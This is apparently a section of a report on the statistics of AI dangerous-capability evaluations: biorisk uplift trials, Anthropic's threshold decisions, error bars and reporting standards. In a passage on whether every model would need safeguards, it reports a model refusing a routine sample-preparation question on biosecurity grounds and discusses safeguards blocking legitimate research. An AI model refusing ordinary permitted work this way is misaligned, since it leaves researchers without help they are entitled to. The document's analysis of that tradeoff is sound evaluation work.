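Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter safeguards for a danger worded much like CB-1. The company called this a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but had not concluded that it had. At the same time, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower standard, ASL-2.

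Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no human uplift trials from the six other developers it examined.

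Groups this small can show only a large uplift. Suppose plans are scored out of 100, the scores within a group have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each group has nine people. The 95% interval for the difference between two groups extends about 20 points either side of the estimate, and the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of around 26 points. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reported that Opus 4 did better than earlier models in internal tests of advising novices. With groups of this size, a somewhat better result is hard to distinguish from chance.

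### The tests of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released three strong models between 1 September and 9 November 2026 and judged that none reached CB-2. The table shows the main published results for two of them.

| Model and test | Size | Result | 95% interval | Stated benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, long virology tasks | 2 tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | None in the text | Above 0.80 |
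| Mythos 5.1, virology questions with images | Not stated | 0.58 | On a chart only | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Mythos 5.1, DNA screening test | 10 pathogens | Met all criteria for 1 | On a chart only | All 10 |
| Mythos 5.1, biology experts' ratings of uplift | On a chart only | Median of 2 out of 4 | None | None |
| Mythos 5.1, team exercise | 5 teams | Specialists slightly ahead | None | None |
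| Mythos 5.2, team exercise | 16 people in each of 2 scenarios | Feasibility no higher than 3 out of 10 | None in the published extracts | None |

The figures for Mythos 5.2 come from extracts of its system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). For the third model, Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) summarises the results as only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1. That summary gives no counts or intervals.

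Sampling error hardly matters for the virology questions with images. The model scored 36 points above the experts' average, and even a test of 20 right-or-wrong questions would have a margin of error of only about 22 points. On the first long virology task, the model's score of 0.81 is much closer to the benchmark of 0.80. It reliably exceeds the benchmark only if its standard error is below about 0.005, which seems unlikely for one long task. A reviewer would rate the claim that the model exceeds this benchmark one level lower, but no decision depended on the claim because Anthropic already treated the model as having CB-1 abilities.

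Updating the software for the image questions changed each model's score by about as much as the two models differ. Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55, and Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic is surely right not to consider these differences meaningful.

Even precise scores on these tests would not settle the CB-1 question. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA screening test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. It also took several scores from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. A longer test would not fix this indirectness or bias.

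### Small panels and the CB-2 decision

The evidence on CB-2 comes largely from a small number of human judgements. Experts rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The three ratings average 2, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 6, which is wider than the scale.

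Anthropic gives more weight to the fact that no expert has yet given any model a 4. The strength of this zero-failure result depends on how many experts there were. If ten had rated the model, up to a quarter of all such experts could still be willing to give it a 4.

The team exercise tested whether biologists without specialist knowledge could match specialists when both had the model and an expert in using it. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists, and all had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop pathogen. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise.

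Five teams are too few to support that conclusion. The top two places could go to any of ten pairs of teams, so if expertise made no difference, the two specialist teams would still take both places one time in ten. No ranking could therefore have reached the usual 5% significance level. The exercise is consistent with anything from no remaining gap to a large one.

In the exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. If their answers were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 57% to 93% and 64% to 97%, but participants worked in teams, so the true intervals are probably wider. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. The extracts don't show how much of the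 difference could be due to the particular teams and graders.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, nobody can judge whether the results are precise enough, because there is no cutoff to compare their intervals with. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also notes that the decision depends on human-run tests and calls for more experts. Adding experts would narrow the intervals but would not establish the cutoff.

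Anthropic gives mostly qualitative reasons for the CB-2 decision. It says Mythos 5.1 had few new ideas and poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Repeated failures of this kind can be good evidence even from a small panel, if the work requires the missing skill. Someone then has to notice when a new model no longer has the weakness, and Mowshowitz doubts that the current method would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

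### What the novice laboratory trial rules out

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, which had their safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant finished all three core tasks.

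Four of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but the interval is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If one more person had finished with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

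This is a randomised comparison of two groups, so GRADE fits it better than it fits a benchmark score. Applying the ratio to the completion rate without AI gives 14 fewer completions per 1,000 people, with an interval from 50 fewer to 107 more. Because the estimate is so close to zero, the claim to rate is that AI makes little or no difference, and rating it requires a minimal important difference (MID). Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. Suppose a developer would worry about 50 more completions per 1,000. A fall in completions would not endanger the public, so only the upper end of the interval matters here.

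That end is more than twice the MID, and the trial had only nine completions in total. Rating the evidence down two levels seems right, as GRADE did for the possible increase in strokes with corticosteroids. If the trial had no other weakness, the wording would be that AI access "may" make little or no difference to whether novices finish. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, which the data on the main outcome alone can't support.

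Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was underpowered. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but hardly anyone finished. At the completion rate they observed without AI, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A trial meant to rule out an important uplift would have to be much larger. If AI truly made no difference and 6.6% finished in each group, the number of people per group needed for an 80% chance of excluding 50 more completions per 1,000 would be

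$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{2 \times 0.066 \times 0.934}{0.05^2} \approx 390$$

That is about 780 people in total, or five times the size of the trial.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model to get more information from the data. For the three core tasks together, the model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. The best estimate moved from slight harm to moderate help because people with AI did better on most of the individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −2 to 29 points. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

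For a typical task of this kind, the model's estimate of the ratio is 1.42, with an upper limit of 2.62. Hong and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence against very large effects. It would reassure a developer whose threshold was a fivefold increase, but not one whose threshold was a doubling. The AI models in the trial are more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about models of late 2026.

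### Above the threshold, below it, or neither

To show that a model is above or below a threshold, a developer needs an interval that lies entirely on that side of it. If the interval contains the threshold, it shows neither, and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. In the table, the threshold is a doubling of novices' success rate. The middle row is Hong's main result, and the other two rows are invented.

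| Interval for the ratio | What it shows | Safeguards if danger must be proved | Safeguards if safety must be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4.1 | Above the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| 0.24 to 2.62 | Neither | No | Yes |
| 0.8 to 1.5 | Below the threshold | No | No |

Under GRADE, the point estimate normally determines which claim reviewers rate. For the middle row, they would rate the claim that uplift is less than twofold and report that it is uncertain. Reporting uncertainty isn't enough for a safety policy, because the developer will release the model either with the safeguards or without them.

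The burden of proof also affects how carefully developers test. A small test rarely proves anything, so it is convenient for developers who add safeguards only when a test proves danger. Having to prove safety instead gives them a reason to run a larger one.

With Opus 4, Anthropic put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, and added the safeguards because it couldn't rule the danger out. Its approach to CB-2 is harder to classify. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still restricted access to the model's more dangerous biological abilities, a safeguard closer to those for a model that might have crossed the threshold. It did the same with Mythos 5.1.

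### Weighing a missed danger against needless safeguards

A burden of proof is a crude way to allow for the two possible mistakes having different costs. Decision theory does it directly. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss if it is real and the developer adds no safeguards, and *C* the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless. Without safeguards, the expected loss is *pL*. With safeguards that work, it is (1 − *p*)*C*, because the cost is wasted only if there was no danger. Adding safeguards is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

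$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

Suppose, for example, that a model is dangerous if it at least doubles novices' success rate. Based on the main result of Hong's trial, the probability of this is about 6% if the error in the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed and nothing else is known. (It is about 7% under the pooled model.) Suppose also that needless safeguards would cost $50 million in blocked research and lost customers, and that missing a real danger would cost $1 billion on average, after allowing for the chance that nobody ever exploits it.

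The developer should add the safeguards if the probability of danger is above 50/1,050, or 4.8%. The probability is only 6%, but that is enough to justify adding them, even though people with AI finished slightly less often in the trial. The expected loss is $47 million with the safeguards and $60 million without them. If missing the danger would cost $500 million, the threshold would be 9.1% and the developer should leave the safeguards out.

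The rule assumes that the safeguards always work. If they would prevent only half the loss, *L* in the formula must be halved. With the original $1 billion, the threshold probability is again 9.1%, and the safeguards are no longer worth their cost. A developer can therefore be right to skip a weak safeguard even when a stronger one at the same price would be justified.

In this example, a developer who adds the safeguards expects to waste $47 million, so it should pay at most that much to find out for certain whether they are needed. People in Hong's trial attended for nearly 150 hours each on average, so a trial of 780 people would take about 115,000 hours. At $100 an hour, including staff and materials, it would cost around $12 million. That could be worth paying, though even a trial of that size would leave some doubt.

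Choosing *p* and *L* is the difficult part. A confidence interval doesn't give the probability of danger, and the 6% came from assuming that nothing else was known. Someone who already thought large uplift was likely would get a higher figure from the same trial. The loss from a biological attack is even more uncertain, and estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Writing the numbers down at least shows whether two people disagree about the evidence or about the consequences.

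### Strong action on weak evidence

GRADE keeps the certainty of evidence separate from the strength of a recommendation. A panel that rates the evidence as low will usually make only a weak recommendation, one that leaves room for patients to choose differently. But the *GRADE Handbook* lists five situations in which a strong recommendation may rest on low certainty:

- A treatment may help in a life-threatening emergency. An example is vitamin K for someone on the blood thinner warfarin who has bleeding in the brain.
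- The benefit is uncertain but the harm or high cost is not, as with whole-body scans to look for cancer in healthy people. The strong recommendation is then against the treatment.
- Two treatments may work equally well, and one is clearly less harmful.
- Two treatments clearly work equally well, and one may be more harmful.
- A treatment has a clear but modest benefit and may cause catastrophic harm.

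The last situation is closest to releasing a model without biology safeguards, which would give users a fairly certain benefit but carry a poorly measured chance of disaster. By this reasoning, a developer can describe the evidence of danger as low certainty and still act firmly on it, which is more honest than overstating the evidence to justify the action.

The list allows strong action only in specific exceptions, not whenever the stakes sound high. Under the second exception, GRADE's reasoning could support a firm recommendation against a safeguard if its benefit is doubtful and its harm to research is well documented.

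### Would every model need safeguards?

One objection to requiring evidence that a model is safe is that small tests can't rule anything out, so every model would end up with safeguards. Those safeguards can block legitimate work. In September 2026, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* put a routine question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis to several models. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the others answered, and an expert gave the best answers from two open-weight models (which anyone can download) 85%, compared with 75% for Opus 5. This is one question and one grader, but it shows how a safeguard can send legitimate researchers to a competitor.

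The objection is right about a rule based only on intervals. Under such a rule, a badly designed test of a harmless old model would trigger safeguards, because the test's interval would include the threshold. The cost-ratio rule avoids this problem because an uninformative test doesn't change the probability of danger. If that probability was 0.1% before the test, it is still 0.1% afterward, far below the 4.8% in the example. A precautionary policy can make such distinctions in practice, since Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the lower standard on the same day it released Opus 4 under the higher one.

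The objection has more force for the strongest models. If missing a danger would be a thousand times as bad as applying needless safeguards, the threshold probability is about 0.1%. A trial like Hong's would need well over 1,000 people to bring the probability of a doubling down to that level, even if it found exactly equal completion rates. It would also take too long. Hong's ran for eight weeks, while Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after that.

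In that case the test results can hardly change the decision, and it seems better to make safeguards standard for all models of that strength than to act as if each model's results will decide whether it needs them. Anthropic already applies the same expanded biology safeguards to Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. It would then be more useful to ask how to make the safeguards cheaper.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. Vetted biomedical organisations can also apply to use Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Both measures lower *C*, which makes precaution easier to justify at any level of evidence.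 The conflict remains because a sophisticated attacker can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little. A developer that adds too many safeguards can relax them a few months later, as Anthropic did, but it can't take back help that an attacker has already received. This argument is weaker if temporary safeguards tend to become permanent, so a developer relying on it should say in advance what evidence would lead it to relax them.

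A single threshold may be the wrong design when most strong models fall in the uncertain range. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic added protections for Mythos 5 even though it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The post proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. Each level could have proportionate safeguards, and a mistake about one level would do less harm than a mistake about a red line. But the levels would be closer together, so telling them apart would require more precise tests, as with the extra threshold at 70% on the chemistry benchmark.

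*Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Such an assessment can use evidence that no single test captures, including the qualitative weaknesses behind the CB-2 decisions. It also makes Mowshowitz's question harder to answer, because the company can reach its judgement without saying what result would have changed it.

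## Rules and proposals for reporting uncertainty

Most people who publish AI benchmarks report scores without any measure of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Treating the papers as a sample gives that figure an interval of 13% to 20%, but the reviewers' judgements are probably a larger source of error. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about three times in four. But whether a paper has error bars is easier to judge than most of the 30 questions the reviewers answered, and it seems very unlikely that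 correcting for these errors would show that most papers report uncertainty.

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 widely used benchmarks against 46 criteria. For 14 of them, the developers had neither run a model more than once nor reported the significance or uncertainty of the results. The remaining 42% is well above Bean's figure, partly because Reuel's team also gave credit for repeated runs. The average score for reporting statistical significance was 5.6 out of 15, where 5 means that the developers mention the subject but do nothing about it.

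*BetterBench* also repeats the advice that a benchmark should reliably detect a 1% improvement. By Wang's rule of thumb, detecting a difference that small takes about 18,000 questions for models that score around 65%, nearly twice as many as DROP has. Few developers could follow this advice, and it would be more useful for them to state the smallest difference their benchmark can detect.

### Error bars in developers' own charts

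The scores most people see come from AI developers, who have started to add error bars without always explaining them. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo looked at charts from around the time of GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind gave standard errors for a mathematics system. Scale AI printed a plus-or-minus figure that its leaderboard calls only a "range". Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. METR was the only organisation Arawjo found that plotted and labelled 95% intervals, though in a very faint colour.

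Anthropic wrote in a caption that it computed error bars "by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo complains that Anthropic didn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. The words "within problems" may matter more, because if Anthropic resampled only the answers to each problem, the bars cover randomness in the answers but not the choice of problems. For a model with eight answers to each of 198 problems, leaving out the choice of problems could shrink the bars from ±5 points to ±1. Reuel and colleagues' advice also leaves out the choice of problems, because they tell developers to compare the spread between runs with the spread between models.

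A reader can't recalculate an interval or check whether the questions came in groups when a developer shows the interval only on a chart and leaves out the number of questions. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.1's virology questions with images.

Results can reach governments without any statement of their uncertainty. The summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 states that AI agents can reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The figures appear to be METR's 80% time horizons, but the sentence gives neither the success rate nor an interval. If the intervals were as wide as METR's usually were in 2025, the true value of the half-hour figure could be anywhere from 15 minutes to an hour. The claim of growth is safer, because a threefold rise is slightly larger than the combined margin of error for the two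 estimates, which is a factor of 2.7 if their errors are unrelated.

### What the rules ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist, which has an item on statistical significance. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to developers who sign it, and they use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

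Three further documents are voluntary. NIST published draft guidelines, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, they are mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) based its July 2026 guide on that draft. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, with 28 criteria in six categories.

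| Document | Uncertainty | Items and runs | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Error bars, intervals or tests for the main claims, or a reason for having none | No planned number | Not covered |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Statistical analysis of the main sources of variation | Trials per item, weighed against cost | No requirement |
| NAAIMES guide | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Power analysis where possible, and several trials per item | Outside its scope |
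| STREAM | A measure of uncertainty | Number of items and runs | The result that would rule a danger in or out |
| EU code | Valid and reproducible evaluations | No fixed number | Measurable risk levels with a safety margin |

The NeurIPS item is the most specific about error bars. Authors who report them should explain how they calculated the bars, what variation the bars cover, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The instructions also warn against symmetric bars that include impossible values, such as the 101.9% upper limit that the usual formula gives for 49 right answers out of 50. But authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as that repeated experiments would cost too much. NeurIPS has used a checklist since 2021 and is one of the six conferences in Bean's review, so asking authors about error bars has evidently not been enough.

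*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a survey of the statistical literature presented at the ICLR conference, concludes that the tools for reporting uncertainty already exist but researchers have adopted them unevenly.

### Planning the sample size in advance

None of the five documents requires evaluators to fix the sample size before they start. An evaluator who adds questions in five equal batches, checks the result after each one and stops as soon as the difference between two models is significant will find a false difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%, and readers would see nothing unusual in the published interval.

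NAAIMES comes closest to dealing with this. Its guide calls preregistration best practice, and describes it as writing, reviewing and approving the planned experiments, and even a draft report of the results, before evaluators start work on the model. However, the guide puts the interpretation of results outside its scope. An evaluator could follow all its advice and publish a well-calculated interval without mentioning any score that would change a decision. (The advice to report uncertainty at all appears in the chapter on debugging, in a list of common problems.)

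NIST's draft of AI 800-2 presents the number of trials per item as a balance between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should instead be a basic requirement, and that nobody should present a single run as proof that an agent is reliable. It draws on a study of 14 models with more than 500 benchmark runs, in which accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 but reliability improved only slightly.

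The Princeton group also wants evaluators to report how results vary between attempts at the same task. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts, because a user can keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do. This is a good reason to publish results for each task, which readers also need for paired comparisons.

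The worst-case reporting that the group requests would take many more runs of each task than the five in its own study. If an agent succeeds all five times, its true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 45%, by the one-sided 95% limit. Evaluators can put a tighter limit on the average failure rate by pooling failure-free runs across many tasks, but an average can hide the high failure rates on individual tasks that a worst-case measure is meant to reveal.

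### Stating the threshold in advance

Developers who follow STREAM state what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and what evidence would have overturned their conclusion. Mowshowitz found this information missing from Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2. The standard has no legal force, but outsiders can use it to assess published reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which predate it.

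The EU code is the only one of the five documents that ties uncertainty to a decision for developers with legal duties. Its safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the results must be right for the test setting, apply to real use, and be the same when someone else repeats the work. Signatories must also define measurable levels of risk and leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments. For example, a developer that set its threshold at 50% might add safeguards at 40% because its tests could understate the model's ability.

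The code doesn't fix the width of the margin, so its effect depends on what regulators accept. Signatories also have to tell the EU's AI Office why they consider a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The public may never see this explanation, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

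For human trials like Hong's, guidance is still at an early stage. NAAIMES leaves uplift studies out of its guide. NIST published a draft on them, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" is short for super intelligence.)

### Standard errors or 95% intervals in charts

Arawjo argues that developers should plot 95% intervals by default. A bar that extends one standard error either side of a score contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost always does. In Arawjo's example, GPT-5.5 seems clearly ahead of its rivals because its bar doesn't overlap theirs. When Arawjo roughly doubles the bars to show 95% intervals, they overlap.

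This advice is right for comparing one model with a threshold. For a score of 31 out of 50, a one-standard-error bar runs from 55% to 69%, which seems comfortably above a threshold of 50%, but the 95% interval includes 50%.

Checking whether error bars overlap is a poor way to compare two models, with either kind of bar. Suppose both scores have the same standard error and their bars just touch. The table shows how often luck alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally good models. The last column uses Wang's rule of thumb that a paired difference has about the same standard error as a single score.

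| Bars that just touch | Gap between the scores | Chance, different questions | Chance, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 2 standard errors | 16% | 5% |
| 95% interval | 3.9 standard errors | 0.6% | 0.01% |

When models answer the same questions, as they usually do, one-standard-error bars that don't overlap are a fairly good sign of a significant difference. Requiring 95% bars not to overlap is much too strict a test. On MATH, Galleon's 95% interval runs from 64.1% to 66.9% and Dreadnought's from 61.6% to 64.4%. These overlap slightly, but the paired interval for Galleon's lead is 1.2 to 3.8 points. Likewise, the overlap that appears when Arawjo doubles the bars doesn't show that GPT-5.5's lead was luck.

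Arawjo acknowledges that overlapping 95% intervals can hide a significant difference, but considers some extra caution arguably justified because benchmarks are imperfect measures. This defence seems weak, because the extra caution shrinks as the benchmark grows, while a flaw in what the benchmark measures does not. It would be better to plot a 95% interval for each model and, where the comparison matters, print the paired interval for the difference alongside.

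The shape of an error bar also affects how people read it. Arawjo describes experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) on the cliff effect, in which viewers treat values just inside a bar as possible and values just outside it as ruled out. Viewers made more accurate judgements from gradient plots, which fade out beyond the 95% interval. Arawjo proposes a version for AI results that is solid within the 95% interval, drops to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and nearly vanishes at 99.9%. GRADE's rule also has a sharp cutoff at its threshold, so showing a gradient plot alongside the rating would help when the rating was a close call.

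### Confidence intervals or Bayesian ones

A 95% Bayesian credible interval, unlike a confidence interval, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and a stated starting assumption. Arawjo calls the distinction largely irrelevant in practice, and NAAIMES accepts either kind of interval.

Arawjo is right even for fairly small benchmarks, provided the starting assumption is neutral. For 49 right answers out of 50, the Wilson interval and the Beta interval differ by a tenth of a percentage point at each end. The choice matters when data are scarce and the starting assumption is strong. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in a test, and two analysts ask how likely it is that the true rate of harmful answers is below 1%. One starts by treating all rates as equally likely, while the other starts by expecting a rate of around 1% (formally, a Beta(1, 99) distribution).

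| Clean trials | All rates equally likely at first | Rate of about 1% expected at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 63% |
| 20 | 19% | 70% |
| 300 | 95% | 98% |

The two analysts almost agree after 300 trials, but after 20 trials the second analyst's 70% comes mostly from the starting assumption. Anyone reporting a Bayesian result should therefore give that assumption and the raw counts alongside it.

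A Bayesian answer is still useful to a developer weighing the risk of missing a danger against the burden of needless safeguards, because that decision requires a probability of danger. Anyone who converts a confidence interval into a probability also makes a starting assumption, usually without stating it.

### Whether error bars give false assurance

An interval can make a badly designed test look scientific. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks and only 7% consisted entirely of randomly chosen items. About 12% relied entirely on data that were easy to get. They give the example of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a language model handles larger numbers. An error bar on that score would be correct for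 AIME-style questions but wouldn't reflect this weakness.

Grading mistakes have a similar effect. The Princeton group used a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench to test whether agents could tell which tasks they would get wrong. When it removed tasks with known errors in the answer key, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures. Some of the apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers being marked wrong, and more runs would have made the result more precise without correcting that error.

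The concern is greatest for large benchmarks. Suppose reasonable changes to the prompt shift a model's score with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the evaluator uses only one prompt. If the two kinds of error are independent, the total error is

$$SE_{total} = \sqrt{SE_{sampling}^2 + SE_{prompt}^2}$$

At a score of 62%, 50 questions give a sampling error of 6.9 points and a total error of 8.0 points, so the usual interval is only about an eighth too narrow. With 10,000 questions, the sampling error falls to 0.5 points but the total error is still 4.0, so the usual interval is about eight times too narrow.

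The interval is still worth reporting. Researchers needed one to know that the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test was too large to be luck, and knowing this gave them more reason to look for its cause. Small tests also have a lot of random error. It makes sense to measure the other errors where possible and report them separately, as physicists often do by giving one figure for statistical error and another for systematic error.

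Varying the prompt is a good first step because it takes little effort. The Princeton group found that agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service that stopped responding, but failed when someone rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. The NIST draft already warns evaluators that their analysis may not account for the prompt format or the test conditions. A developer could go further and publish the scores from two or three reasonable prompts, although this would not show whether the benchmark contains the right questions.

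### A complete entry

A full report of one result fits in a short table. This example uses an invented test of the chemistry model whose developer has promised safeguards if its accuracy is above 50%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's accuracy on unseen questions of this kind is above 50% |
| Threshold | 50%, fixed before testing |
| Planned size and power | 200 questions, which give an 81% chance of showing that accuracy is above 50% if it is really 60%, even with one answer each |
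| Questions | 200, unrelated to one another and never published. The developer tuned the prompt on 600 others |
| Runs | 3 answers to each question at the model's recommended temperature |
| Score | 61.5% (369 of 600 answers) |
| 95% interval | 56.0% to 67.0% |
| Method | Average the three answers to each question, then calculate the standard error (2.8 points) from the 200 averages |
| Grading | Answer key, with no AI judge |
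| Outside the interval | Two other prompts, chosen in advance, scored 59% and 64% |
| Illustrative rating | No deduction for imprecision |

Treating the 600 answers as independent would have given an interval of 57.6% to 65.4%, which is too narrow for a claim about unseen questions. Readers can also substitute their own threshold in the threshold row. For someone who would act only above 65%, the claim would be that the model's accuracy is below 65%, and its rating would drop one level because the interval includes 65%.
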